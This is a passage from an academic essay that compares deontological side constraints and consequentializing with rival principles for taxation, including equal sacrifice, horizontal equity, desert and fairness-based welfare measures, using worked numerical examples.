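Nozick rejected the "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of rights, because it keeps the utilitarian structure and only changes what goes into the total. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate his point with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot in which ten innocent people would die. A utilitarian can often avoid recommending the execution, for example because people might find out and stop trusting the courts. But if such side effects are negligible, even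 someone who counts only violations has to recommend it, since the rioters would violate ten people's right to life and the sheriff only one person's. If rights are side constraints, the sheriff may not execute the innocent person even to prevent those ten violations.

Nozick based the constraints on people's capacity to shape their lives according to an overall plan, which he thought gives life its meaning. Essential Scholars (2022), in a guide to his thought, concludes that recognising other people as real means not using them for someone else's ends.

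It can be hard to say which acts use people in this way. The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) considers a flood or an unmanned missile heading for a large city, which someone could redirect towards a country town. Many people who would forbid the execution would allow an official to divert the flood, although both acts kill some people and save more. This may be because the sheriff needs the prisoner's death to calm the mob, whereas diverting the flood would save the city even if the town were empty. A constraint that banned every policy with innocent victims would also rule out diverting the flood.

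Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses Nozick of inferring too much from the separateness of persons. That separateness is a good reason to give each person some protection from being sacrificed to others, but it does not follow that this protection covers all of a person's property, or that it holds however much is at stake. Nozick left open whether one may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe. If one may, someone has to decide how bad the catastrophe must be, which seems to require the kind of weighing Ross described.

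### The paradox of deontology

Philosophers call theories with such constraints deontological. The main objection to them is that they seem irrational. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, expresses this objection by asking why we should not minimise the number of rights violations if respecting everyone's rights is equally important.

Bruns (2021) separates two puzzles. The first, about rationality, is that it looks inconsistent to object to a kind of harm yet refuse to reduce the amount of it. The second, about value, is that when many people face a severe harm, it seems inappropriate to care about anything except reducing that harm. Solving the first puzzle can make the second more pressing. A deontologist can escape the charge of inconsistency by holding that constraints protect something other than people's safety from harm, but must then explain to the ten potential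 victims of the riot why this other thing matters more than their lives.

Some deontologists reply that each agent has a special responsibility for their own acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, but Abe is responsible for his own promise in a way that he isn't for theirs. The duty to keep one's promises is agent-relative because it gives Abe and Bert different aims.

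This reply is less convincing if all the violations would be the agent's own. Daniel Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, describes someone who has set a trolley rolling towards five people and can now stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him would reduce the number of people this agent murders from five to one, yet it still seems wrong. Similarly, a council might be able to approve one unlawful seizure today and so prevent its own tax office from making two next year. If the council aimed to commit as few violations as possible, it would approve today's seizure.

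Steuwer defends a version of the reply based on the relation between the agent and the would-be victims. On such a view, the council's duty to today's owner forbids it to seize the house. That seems closer to the truth than a concern with clean hands. But the council also owes something to next year's two owners, and a defender of the view needs to explain why they cannot insist that it seize the one house now.

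Other deontologists appeal to the status of persons. Bruns defends "hyperinviolability", which gives people's moral standing priority over the significance of what might happen to them. A person's inviolability consists in what others may permissibly do to them. If the sheriff may execute one innocent person to save ten, then everyone, including the ten, is a person whom an official may kill when doing so would save enough others. The execution would save more lives, but it would not make anyone more inviolable. So someone can rationally value inviolability and refuse to execute the innocent person.

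Shelly Kagan has objected that people might equally value having a status that requires others to save them, and that a rule allowing the execution would raise this status for everyone. Defenders of constraints must then argue that being inviolable matters more than having a strong claim to rescue. I think the disagreement is about the relative value of these two statuses, and neither side can settle it by accusing the other of inconsistency.

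### Rewriting principles as objectives

A consequentialist can also try to build the constraints into the ranking of outcomes. Sen had shown that even minimal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, and in *Rights and Agency* (1982) he argued that respect for rights can be part of what makes a state of affairs good. He also allowed the ranking to depend on who is evaluating. Abe may then rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, while a bystander ranks them the other way round.

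In 1993 James Dreier turned this into a general method, which builds whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. Philosophers call this consequentialising. S. A. Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that one can rewrite an absolute ban on lying this way by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Douglas Portmore ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to prefer them. Abe, for example, has a reason to prefer keeping his own promise because he has a special responsibility for it.

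Philosophers have different reasons for rewriting a principle as an objective to maximise. Portmore wants to keep what makes utilitarianism attractive, which Philippa Foot traced to the thought that nobody could be right to want the worse of two outcomes. Dreier thinks that a principle and its rewritten version are the same theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Seth Lazar uses the method to apply decision theory to duties under uncertainty.

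Lazar's use is probably the most helpful to an adviser. Suppose a tax office is 90% sure that someone owes a penalty. A rule against penalising the innocent does not settle whether the office should go ahead. If a wrongful penalty has a large negative value, the office can multiply that value by 10% and compare the result with the harm of letting a guilty person off. The size of the value matters, because if it were infinite, the office could never penalise anyone unless it was certain.

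### Does the new objective explain the advice?

An objective can give the right advice without explaining why it is right. Ross argued in 1939 that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. Portmore reverses this order and holds that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another.

Principles on either side can be rewritten in the other side's terms, so the fact that this is possible favours neither. A Kantian thinks that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. The resulting theory would make the same recommendations as utilitarianism, but few people would conclude that utilitarianism is really about respect.

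Muñoz finds a tension in the project. If one thinks the whole point of acting is to produce outcomes, he argues, then the idea that it cannot be wrong to bring about the best outcome is compelling. But pushing the man off the footbridge has better effects than leaving him there, because one person dies instead of five. To rank pushing him as worse, the consequentialiser has to count the killing itself as bad, apart from its effects. That means accepting that there is more to an act than what it produces, which removes the reason for insisting on consequentialism.

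Christopher Howard objects that the rewritten theory gives the wrong reason why killing is wrong. He argues that it would be wrong to kill one person to stop the mafia from killing five because of the value of that one person, not because the killer ought to prefer not killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on behalf of consequentialisers that the victim's value may explain why the agent ought to prefer not killing, and that this preference may in turn explain why killing is wrong. This reply is coherent, but if the victim's value already explains the duty, it is unclear what the preference adds.

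Suppose the richer resident releases the council from its promise. The council is now free to choose the top tax. An adviser who had given the broken promise a negative score would have to remove that score, because the council no longer owes the resident anything. The revised objective still gives the right answer, but the adviser has derived that objective from the duty.

### Brown's limits

Hammond admitted that full enough descriptions of consequences make consequentialism a tautology. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that some theories resist even generous redescription. Brown treats the outcome of an act as the whole world that would result, so it can include promises, motives and the act itself. A theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds fits it, in the sense that the permissible options are always the highest-ranked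 ones available. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** the same options are permissible for any agent who faces the same menu.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every menu contains at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is wrong when both are available, then y is wrong on every menu that includes x.

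Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one possible world France breaks a treaty and Spain does not, and in another the reverse is true. If each state must avoid breaking treaties itself, France ought to choose the second world and Spain the first. A separate ranking for each state would fit these duties, but then there is no single good that both ought to maximise. Brown shows that many different rankings could combine the two into one list of outcomes-for-France and outcomes-for-Spain and fit equally well, because no one ever chooses between an outcome for France and an outcome for Spain.

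Absolute prohibitions can violate the condition on dilemmas. If a government has promised never to raise taxes and never to cut pensions, but must do one or the other, a theory that forbids breaking any promise leaves it with no permissible option. Consequentialism cannot reproduce this verdict, because it permits the highest-ranked option, and a complete ranking of a finite menu always has at least one.

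Dominance fails for some fairly ordinary standards. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the policies produce 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the policy that produces 80 is unacceptable. If they produce 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so the policy that produces 80 is acceptable, although the one that produces 100 is available both times.

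Brown concludes that deontologists need not make the odd-sounding claim that people sometimes ought not to maximise the good. They can instead say that there is no such thing as "the good" in the consequentialist's sense, a single thing that it is always right, and only right, to maximise. Sher reaches a related conclusion about taxes, that changing the welfare weights cannot in general capture broader ethical values.

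### The polite guest

Two examples show more exactly where a ranking fails. In the first, from Sen, a host offers a guest a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake. The guest wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest slice, so takes the medium one. If the plate has only the small and medium slices, the guest takes the small one.

No fixed ranking of the slices fits both choices. With two slices on the plate, the guest rejects the medium one, so the small slice must rank above it. But then the medium slice cannot be the right choice from three, since the small one is still there and ranks above it. An incomplete ranking fails too, because this reasoning does not depend on completeness.

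The guest breaks a rule that Sen called property α, or contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible on a large menu stay permissible if some of the other options are removed. Under a companion rule, property β, if two options are both permissible on a small menu, adding options must leave both permissible or neither. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on rational choice, gives the standard theorem that choices obey both rules if and only if they reveal an underlying preference relation, in which x ranks above y whenever someone chooses x and passes over y.

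Redescribing the options can make the guest's choices fit a ranking. Suppose "medium, leaving a larger slice" and "medium, taking the largest" count as different options. The guest then ranks the first above any small slice and the second below a small slice that leaves a larger one. This description still rules out some choices. For example, it implies that replacing the large slice with an enormous one would make no difference to what the guest takes. But if the description of each option lists everything else on the plate, no two menus share an option, and any choices will fit some ranking.

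Public officials can face the same choice when they set their own pay. Ministers who think it improper to take the highest salary on offer might choose the middle of three salaries but the lower of two. An adviser who draws up the shortlist could then raise their pay by adding an extravagant option that nobody will choose. The ministers' principle is reasonable, but it works only if the shortlist isn't controlled by someone who wants a particular result.

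### All or nothing

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a different pattern. Two children are in deadly danger. A bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because saving either child requires such a great sacrifice. Saving only one seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Yet saving one would be permissible if it were impossible to save both.

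| Available options | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Nothing, save one | Both |
| Nothing, save two | Both |
| Save one, save two | Save two |
| Nothing, save one, save two | Nothing, save two |

No complete ranking of the options by goodness fits these judgements. If doing nothing and saving one are both permissible when they are the only options, they must be equally good. When all three options are available, doing nothing is permissible, so no option is better. Saving one is equally good, so it should also be permissible, but it is wrong.

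An incomplete ranking does fit, with saving two better than saving one and doing nothing not ranked against either. If an option is permissible whenever no available option is better, this single comparison reproduces every row of the table. In Sen's terms, the permissible options are maximal but need not be optimal. The pattern obeys property α but violates β, because adding the option of saving two makes saving one wrong and leaves doing nothing permissible, though both were permissible before.

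Sen's adviser in the road example gave advice of this form. The original top tax ruled out its costly version but was not ranked against the top tax with transfer. Brown describes a similar view, which he associates with some economists who reject comparisons of well-being between people. On this view a policy is wrong if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off, and otherwise it is permissible. Brown does not count such views as consequentialist, even when he allows incomplete rankings, because more than one ranking may fit their verdicts. Only one ranking fits the verdicts on the three options in Horton's case, but more than one fits when options differ only trivially, such as doing nothing while standing and doing nothing while sitting. Both are permissible, and the pattern of verdicts cannot show whether they are equally good or unranked.

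The incomplete ranking may not order the options by how good they are. Most people would say that saving one child is better than saving none. Muñoz accepts this in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* and explains the pattern with two sets of numbers, one for reasons and one for prerogatives. Reasons favour an act and can make it a duty, while prerogatives, such as the bystander's right not to give up their arms, only make it permissible.

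| | Nothing | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An option is permissible if its reasons and prerogatives together are at least as weighty as the reasons for each alternative. Doing nothing has a total of 11, more than the 10 for saving two, so it is permissible. Saving one has only 5, so it is wrong if the bystander can save two. Here the reasons form a complete ranking, with saving two at the top and doing nothing at the bottom, but the bystander does not have to choose the top option. This account therefore separates the right from maximising, even though it permits the same acts as the incomplete ranking.

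Tucker argues in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality* that a wrong act cannot be morally better than a permissible one, because morality would then recommend an act that it also forbids. On this view, saving one is better than doing nothing when those are the only options, but worse when the bystander could save both. This keeps the ranking consistent with what is permissible, but makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available.

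The pattern also raises a question about what to advise someone who will not do the best thing. Suppose a ministry may spend 10 on vaccines abroad or keep the money. One programme would protect twice as many children as another for the same 10, but the minister is willing to fund only the one that protects fewer. Horton suggested that a person willing to make the sacrifice can no longer use it as an excuse, and so ought to choose the option that saves more children. Theron Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, replies that this rules out generosity beyond the call of duty, because anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it.

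Pummer's own solution is a conditional permission to save one if you are not going to save both. He supports it with a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. It is permissible to press neither and wrong to press the first. But it would be absurd to tell someone who refuses to press the second button that they ought to let the hundred children die. By the same reasoning, the adviser should tell the minister that the smaller programme is the wrong choice, but should not recommend cancelling it if the larger one is politically impossible.

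### When the agent is a government

The bystander is permitted to do nothing because the arms are the bystander's own. A ministry spends other people's money, so it cannot claim the same prerogative. If the ministry is permitted to keep the 10, it must be because taxpayers have a claim to the money or have not authorised the ministry to spend it abroad. The guest's restraint may not carry over either. Politeness gives a guest a reason to leave the largest slice for others, but an official who divides a relief fund between three districts keeps none of it.

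Agent-relative duties raise a different problem, because the adviser is not the agent. Suppose the sheriff asks for advice. If constraints give only the sheriff a reason not to execute the prisoner, the adviser might still prefer that the sheriff did it, since fewer people would die. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, reposted from his blog by Philosophy News, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this position look ridiculous by imagining a deontologist who watches the footbridge and shouts "Push!" to the person on it. Philosophy News also carries his account of Tom Dougherty's solution, in which the rule against doing wrong to prevent more wrongdoing takes an agent-neutral form, so that everyone has the same aim. The adviser and the sheriff can then agree that the sheriff should not execute the prisoner.

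An adviser who keeps the agent-relative view can also reply that the sheriff asked what the sheriff ought to do, not what the adviser would like to happen, so an honest answer has to describe the sheriff's duties. This reply works as long as the adviser can put personal preferences aside, as lawyers and doctors often do.

Governments may also have different duties from private people. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that the distinction between acts and omissions means little for a government, which is always choosing between policies and is responsible for the harms it fails to prevent. If they are right, the sheriff cannot treat the riot as someone else's wrongdoing. But many legal rights count against this view. Constitutions forbid the state to punish people without trial because it has the power to do so and officials will often believe they have a good reason.

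Taxation depends on such a difference. If a neighbour took 10 from the richer resident to mend the road, most people would call it theft, however good the road was, but the council may collect the same 10 as a tax. An adviser who works from principles has to explain what gives the council this permission and how far it extends.

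## What does advice from principles recommend on taxes?

Economists based tax advice on principles long before anyone wrote down a social welfare function. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith proposed four maxims. Three concern administration. A tax should be certain and not arbitrary, fall due when it is convenient to pay, and take little from people beyond what reaches the treasury. The other maxim, on fairness, is that subjects should contribute in proportion to their abilities. Smith measured ability by "the revenue which they respectively enjoy under the protection of the state". That phrase combines two principles that later writers separated, payment according to ability and payment according to benefit.

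To compare the main principles, suppose that the two people with incomes of 20 and 80 live in a state that needs 20 in revenue, and that the tax doesn't affect what either earns. A utilitarian who assumes that both have the same concave utility function would divide the remaining 80 equally, regardless of who earned it, because equal incomes maximize the sum of utilities, as in the road example. Each person ends up with 40, so the richer person pays 40 and the poorer person receives 20.

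### Payment for benefits

Under the benefit principle, people pay for public services roughly as they pay for private ones. If the state spends its 20 on street lighting that both people value equally, each owes 10. In his version of the principle, Smith compared the citizens of a nation to the joint tenants of a great estate, who share the cost of running it in proportion to their interests in it. Someone with four times the other's income then has four times as much at stake and owes 16 of the 20.

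In *Revisiting the Classical View of Benefit-Based Taxation*, Weinzierl (2016) brings a similar idea into modern tax theory by tying a person's benefit from public goods to their ability to earn. If courts and roads raise a surgeon's income far more than a cleaner's, the surgeon owes more for them. How much more depends on how strongly public goods and talent reinforce each other, which economists could in principle estimate.

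People may also value the same service differently. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a price that reflects what a little more of the service is worth to them. In *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet report that critics find Lindahl's solution too indeterminate, and that two identical people can face different prices.

The benefit principle is harder to apply to poor relief, because it makes no sense to charge people the full cost of a grant they have just received. One answer is that taxpayers also benefit if they care whether other people are poor. That would justify some transfers, but only up to the amount taxpayers would willingly pay to relieve poverty.

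### Equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill rejected the benefit principle in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He argued that the weak would suffer most without the state's protection, so a tax based on benefit would charge them the most. He held instead that equality of taxation "means equality of sacrifice".

The principle becomes exact once sacrifice means lost utility. A person with income y who pays tax T loses u(y) − u(y − T), and equal sacrifice requires this loss to be the same number, s, for everyone. If utility is the natural logarithm of income, then

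ln y − ln(y − T) = s, so (y − T)/y = e^(−s), and T = (1 − e^(−s)) y.

The term in brackets does not depend on y, so everyone pays the same share of their income. To raise 20 from a total of 100, the share has to be 20%. The poorer person pays 4 and the richer pays 16, and each loses 0.223 units of utility.

Other utility functions give other taxes:

| Rule | Tax on 20 | Tax on 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | −20 | 40 |
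| Equal sacrifice, u = −1/income | 1.41 | 18.59 |
| Equal sacrifice, u = ln(income) | 4 | 16 |
| Equal sacrifice, u = √income | 6.46 | 13.54 |
| Equal charge | 10 | 10 |

With the square-root function from the road example, the poorer person pays 32% of their income and the richer person 17%, so diminishing marginal utility is not enough to make an equal-sacrifice tax progressive. Differentiating the condition for equal sacrifice gives 1 − T′(y) = u′(y)/u′(y − T). The average tax rate rises with income when this ratio is smaller than (y − T)/y, which holds if c·u′(c) falls as c rises. For that to happen, doubling someone's income has to cut their marginal utility by more than half, but with the square-root function it cuts it by only 29%.

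Young (1986), in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle*, observes that many plausible utility functions produce strictly regressive taxes in this way. He also considers an equal rate of sacrifice, where everyone gives up the same proportion of their utility. Only one family of utility functions is consistent with this rule if tax rates must be progressive, never negative and independent of scale. An adviser who wants both equal sacrifice and progressive rates therefore has much less choice of utility function than Mill's formula suggests.

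Equal sacrifice usually does not minimize total sacrifice, although Mill thought it would. With logarithmic utility, taxes of 4 and 16 reduce the two people's combined utility by 0.446 units, whereas taking all 20 from the richer person reduces it by 0.288. Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that minimizing the total requires equal sacrifice at the margin, which means taking from the highest incomes first.

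The equal-sacrifice adviser and the utilitarian can disagree even when they use the same utility function, because the equal-sacrifice adviser measures losses relative to people's pre-tax incomes, while the utilitarian considers only what people have after tax. Equal sacrifice also doesn't need a utilitarian premise. *On the Principle of Equal Sacrifice in Income Taxation* (Ok 1995) reports that Young derived it in 1988 from more basic principles of distributive justice, for the case where the revenue to be raised is fixed.

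### Equal treatment of equals

Horizontal equity is the principle that a tax should treat equals equally. In a 1976 article on tax reform, Martin Feldstein defined this to mean that two people who would be equally well off without the tax should be equally well off with it. The principle does not settle how to divide the tax of 20 between people with incomes of 20 and 80, but it does apply if a third person also earns 20. It also applies to reforms. Someone who bought a house because the law let owners deduct their mortgage interest may lose a great deal when the deduction ends, while an otherwise similar tenant loses nothing. Feldstein therefore considered the losses of people who had relied on existing law a reason to change it cautiously.

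Maximising a social objective can require unequal treatment of equals. If tall people earn more on average, a utilitarian government can raise total welfare by taxing height. Fleurbaey and Maniquet note that tall people with low skills then pay more than short people who earn just as little. Economists call height a tag here, an observable feature that matters only because it is correlated with something the tax office cannot observe.

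Economists joke about height taxes, but governments have used other tags. Slemrod (2025) recounts in *Taxing Identity* that English Catholics paid double land tax until 1794. Modern tax codes seldom name a group but can still affect groups differently. In the United States, unmarried women pay an average federal income tax rate of 6.3%, compared with 10.9% for unmarried men. Progressive rates explain less than 60% of that gap. Within income classes, the gap arises mostly because unmarried women more often live with dependants and so qualify for child-related benefits.

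Whether that violates horizontal equity depends on whether a person with a child is the equal of a childless person with the same income. Most people would probably say not, since the parent has more to pay for. The legal scholar Dorothy Brown makes a similar but more contested argument that discrimination leaves Black and white American households with equal incomes unequally able to pay. If she is right, a tax that depends only on income treats unequal households alike. The principle can be applied only after someone has decided which differences count, and people who disagree about that will all claim that it supports them.

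### Desert and entitlement

The economist Greg Mankiw argued in 2010 that people should receive what they deserve, and that in a competitive market a person's income reflects the value of what they contributed to production. He still accepts taxes on pollution and taxes that pay for public goods. He would have people pay for public goods according to how much they benefit, so desert by itself does not settle whether the tax should be split 10 and 10 or 4 and 16. It does rule out taking 40 from the richer person to level incomes.

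A person's pay can differ from their contribution because their work may also harm or benefit other people. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl studied in 2017 how taxes could correct for these effects, which vary by profession. They found that taxing or subsidising occupations directly would work much better than an income tax, since harmful and helpful jobs can pay the same. No tax can correct a second problem, which is that the market value of a person's work can change when the work does not. If a singer's rival retires, the market value of the singer's work rises, but it is hard to see why the singer now deserves more.

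Libertarians who follow Nozick avoid that difficulty by relying on entitlement. Nozick held that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone who held it justly, whether or not they deserve it. An heir or a lottery winner can therefore be entitled to a fortune. Taxing earnings to redistribute them violates a right on this view, and Nozick compared it to forced labour. The state in the example could collect its 20 only if it needed the money to protect people's rights, and perhaps only through an equal charge or another tax based on benefit. Some libertarians go further, such as Murray Rothbard, who called equal sacrifice "as untenable as asking for equal slavery" in *Power and Market*.

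Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel replied to such views in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Slemrod reports that they accept that people have a right to their income but think the moral force of that right depends on the institutions under which they acquired the income. The richer person would not have had the 80 without a state, because it is partly a product of courts, contract law and schools, which taxes pay for. This is a serious objection to treating pre-tax income as a natural baseline, and it also applies to equal sacrifice, but it does not show that pre-tax income is irrelevant. A legal system that lets people earn money on known terms gives them reasonable expectations, and an adviser can give weight to those expectations without believing in natural property rights.

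### When people can work less

So far neither person's earnings depended on the tax. Since James Mirrlees's work in 1971, economists have usually assumed that people respond to taxes and that the government can see what they earn but not how able they are.

Suppose the two people earn 20 and 80 when untaxed, and each earns √(1 − t) times as much when the state takes a share t of every dollar. Each person's utility is the logarithm of after-tax income net of a money cost of effort, and that cost is such that earning this amount is the person's best choice. The utilitarian can no longer give both people 40, because neither would earn anything if they ended up with the same income however much they earned.

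If the state can use only a flat rate and an equal grant, the utilitarian optimum is now a rate of about 36%. Earnings fall to 16 and 64, and the tax raises 28.8. The state keeps its 20, and the remaining 8.8 pays for two grants of 4.4. After the grant, the poorer person pays about 1.4 and the richer about 18.6.

A proportional tax still imposes equal sacrifice under these assumptions, but the rate must rise from 20% to nearly 23% to bring in the same revenue. The two people again pay 4 and 16. The equal charge stays at 10 each and does not discourage work, because nobody can reduce it by earning less.

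The utilitarian's tax on the richer person has fallen from 40 to 18.6, close to the equal-sacrifice figure. But the utilitarian would go back to 40 if people stopped responding to the tax, whereas the equal-sacrifice adviser would not. Feldstein criticized the Mirrlees Review, a major study of the British tax system, for assuming, in his view, that only disincentives limit redistribution. Mirrlees himself had found in 1974 where this assumption leads if everyone has the same preferences and the government can observe ability. A utilitarian government would then normally leave the more able worse off than the less able, because it would make them work more without letting them consume more to compensate.

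### Three roles for a principle

One way for an adviser to combine such principles with an objective is to use a principle as a constraint. Suppose the utilitarian accepts that the state may not take more than a quarter of anyone's income. If incomes are fixed, the richer person then pays 20 and the poorer person pays nothing, because the constraint rules out every transfer that would raise the sum further.

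Berg (2020), in *Revealing Inequality Aversion from Tax Policy*, treats horizontal equity as such a constraint. Governments have more and more information about individuals but use little of it to set taxes, which makes sense if they refuse to discriminate on certain characteristics. Berg uses the taxes a government sets under that restriction to infer how much it cares about inequality. Slemrod notes that even Louis Kaplow, who rejects horizontal equity as a separate criterion, thinks a ban on unacceptable tax bases would better address people's dislike of unequal treatment.

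A principle can also be a rule of thumb that an objective justifies. A utilitarian might support a complete ban on taxing people by religion because governments have often used that power to persecute minorities, and because officials who judged each case separately would make harmful mistakes. Smith's maxim that taxes should be certain is easy to defend in the same way. One can find out whether an adviser holds a principle as a rule of thumb or as a constraint by asking whether they would break it if doing so would clearly do more good, including in the long run.

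In its remaining role, as an ingredient, the principle helps determine the objective, which the adviser then maximises in the usual way.

### Fairness in the measure of well-being

Fleurbaey and Maniquet use principles to decide how to compare people who have different preferences about work and consumption. The example avoided this problem by giving both people the same utility function. Measuring satisfaction directly would favour people with expensive tastes, who need more money to be equally happy. Fleurbaey and Maniquet think any choice of measure relies on ethical assumptions, so they propose to choose one on grounds of fairness.

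They use money-metric utility, an idea of Paul Samuelson's. It is the lump sum a person would have to receive or pay to be exactly as satisfied as they are now, if they could instead work as much as they liked, untaxed, at some stated wage. It rises whenever the person gets something they prefer, so it respects their preferences. The choice of the stated wage reflects a view of fairness.

Suppose both people work full time whatever happens, and their wages are 20 and 80. If the stated wage is each person's own, the measure is what the state gives them, or minus what it takes. If the stated wage is 50 for both, the measure is their after-tax income minus 50.

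| Stated wage | Scores under an equal charge (taxes of 10 and 10) | Scores with equal final incomes (taxes of −20 and 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | −10 and −10 | 20 and −40 |
| 50 for both | −40 and 20 | −10 and −10 |

The maximin rule ranks policies by the lowest individual score. It selects the equal charge, a head tax that a libertarian might accept, if the scores use each person's own wage, and equal final incomes if they use a common wage. Economists usually regard maximin as the most egalitarian of the standard rules, but it can require a head tax if the measure of well-being already includes a claim to one's own earning power.

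The version with a common wage combines two principles. People with the same preferences should end up equally well off even if their skills differ, and the state should not redistribute when everyone has the same skill. A person who earns less by choosing more leisure therefore has no automatic claim on someone with the same wage who works longer. If poor health makes it harder for a person to enjoy what they have, Fleurbaey and Maniquet would include health in that person's situation rather than treat the difference as a matter of taste.

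An earlier paper, *Fair Income Tax* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006), derives a simple test for comparing tax schedules from a weak preference for transfers that reduce inequality and the rule against redistribution between people with equal skills. Under this test, a schedule is better the lower its highest average tax rate on low incomes. Officials could apply the test without measuring anyone's utility. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's 2011 book, *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, develops the general theory.

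In *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, Piacquadio (2017) derives a different objective from a similar starting point. Critics of utilitarianism say that comparing people's utilities has little objective basis, and that justice concerns what people have, not how happy it makes them. Piacquadio's criterion uses only each person's ranking of the options and relies on fairness to compare people. When two people have the same preferences but one has more of several goods, an axiom called equal-preference transfer requires society to approve of moving some of those goods to the person with less. Another axiom, separability, roughly means that people whom a policy does not affect should not influence its ranking. Together with separability, efficiency and continuity, the fairness axioms imply that the criterion must be a sum of well-being indices.

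The resulting sum looks utilitarian, but its indices come from the axioms, not from measurements of happiness. In a supplement to the paper, Piacquadio shows that no criterion satisfies the axioms if the theory has to cover people whose preferences are convex (they like mixtures of goods) but cannot be represented by any concave utility function.

An adviser can therefore start from principles and arrive at a social objective that applies to large reforms as well as small ones, although Rawls would not have called that objective teleological in the classical sense.

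### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that many people accept some of these principles and reject the utilitarian recommendation. In a 2014 study that Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe, Weinzierl asked respondents about tax schemes. Of those who answered, 20% favoured a scheme like equal sacrifice and 13% favoured a poll tax, which takes the same amount from everyone, so a third wanted even the poorest to contribute. The rest favoured redistribution towards the poorest, but less than a utilitarian sum or maximin would recommend.

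Weinzierl (2017), in *Popular acceptance of inequality due to innate brute luck*, gave American respondents hypothetical cases that isolated features of the tax problem. In some cases, two people had unequal outcomes purely because of innate luck. The standard theory recommends removing such inequality completely, but a large share of respondents resisted doing so. A similar share preferred the classical benefit-based reason for taxes to the usual one, diminishing marginal utility.

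These findings are evidence against the claim that the utilitarian objective simply expresses what society wants. An adviser to a democratic government has reason to consider them, both to learn the public's aims and to judge whether a reform would last. Weinzierl also uses such views to explain existing policy. In a 2016 paper, he shows that an objective balancing the benefit principle against the utilitarian sum can match several features of actual taxes.

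The surveys cannot show that a tax is fair. Most Southern American states used poll taxes from the 1890s to keep Black citizens from voting, and Slemrod writes that few supporters tried to hide the purpose. These taxes were unjust no matter how many voters approved of them. The surveys do not single out one principle either, since only a fifth of respondents favored equal sacrifice in 2014. Answers also depend on how researchers frame the question. A review by Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert found that people's intuitions about distributive justice change with context and distinguish needs from tastes. Such variation seems reasonable, but it means that drawing a rule for a whole tax system from answers about two imaginary people is risky.

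### When principles conflict

The main objection to advice from principles is that the principles conflict. In the example, the richer person's tax bill ranges from 10 to 18.59 depending on the principle, even leaving redistribution aside.

The conflict is just as clear in practice. In *Horizontal Equity of Taxation*, Bachas, Hoy and colleagues simulated the tax systems of 25 developing countries, where governments struggle to tax the self-employed. Employees can therefore pay much more than self-employed people with the same income. In their simulations, reforms that improved vertical equity, the fair treatment of people with different incomes, worsened horizontal equity by a comparable amount. Survey respondents were widely concerned about the unequal taxation of people with the same income. Telling them more about it increased their concern but did not shift their tax preferences towards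 correcting it.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet point out that no policy can always satisfy both of their principles when they are applied to every pair of people. Suppose there are four people, two who could earn 20 and two who could earn 80. In each pair, one person works full time on any terms, and the other never works and lives on whatever the state provides. The rule against redistribution between people with equal skills means that the state must pay the same amount, a, to both people who could earn 20, and the same amount, b, to both who could earn 80. The two workers have the same preferences, so they should be equally well off. This means 20 + a must equal 80 + b, which makes a larger than b by 60. But the two who never work also have the same preferences, and they are equally well off only if a equals b.

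Ross would have left such conflicts to judgement, as he did with prima facie duties. A minister might decide that horizontal equity matters more when unequal treatment is based on religion than when it results from weak enforcement. Judgement can take account of details that no rule covers. But it also lets a minister choose the tax first and find a principle for it afterwards, and in the example a minister could respectably defend nearly any bill between 10 and 18.59. Requiring ministers to publish their reasons and apply the same reasons in the next case reduces this danger but does not remove it.

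A priority rule is less flexible. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's common-wage measure puts compensation for low skills first, and the rule against redistribution holds exactly only for people whose actual wage equals the stated one. They also describe measures that come closer to the opposite order. But strict priority can be hard to accept. If horizontal equity always came first, a poor country might have to give up a tax on high salaries that paid for its hospitals because it could not yet collect the same tax from self-employed lawyers. Weinzierl's compromise objective avoids this by balancing two principles with a single number, which somebody has to choose.

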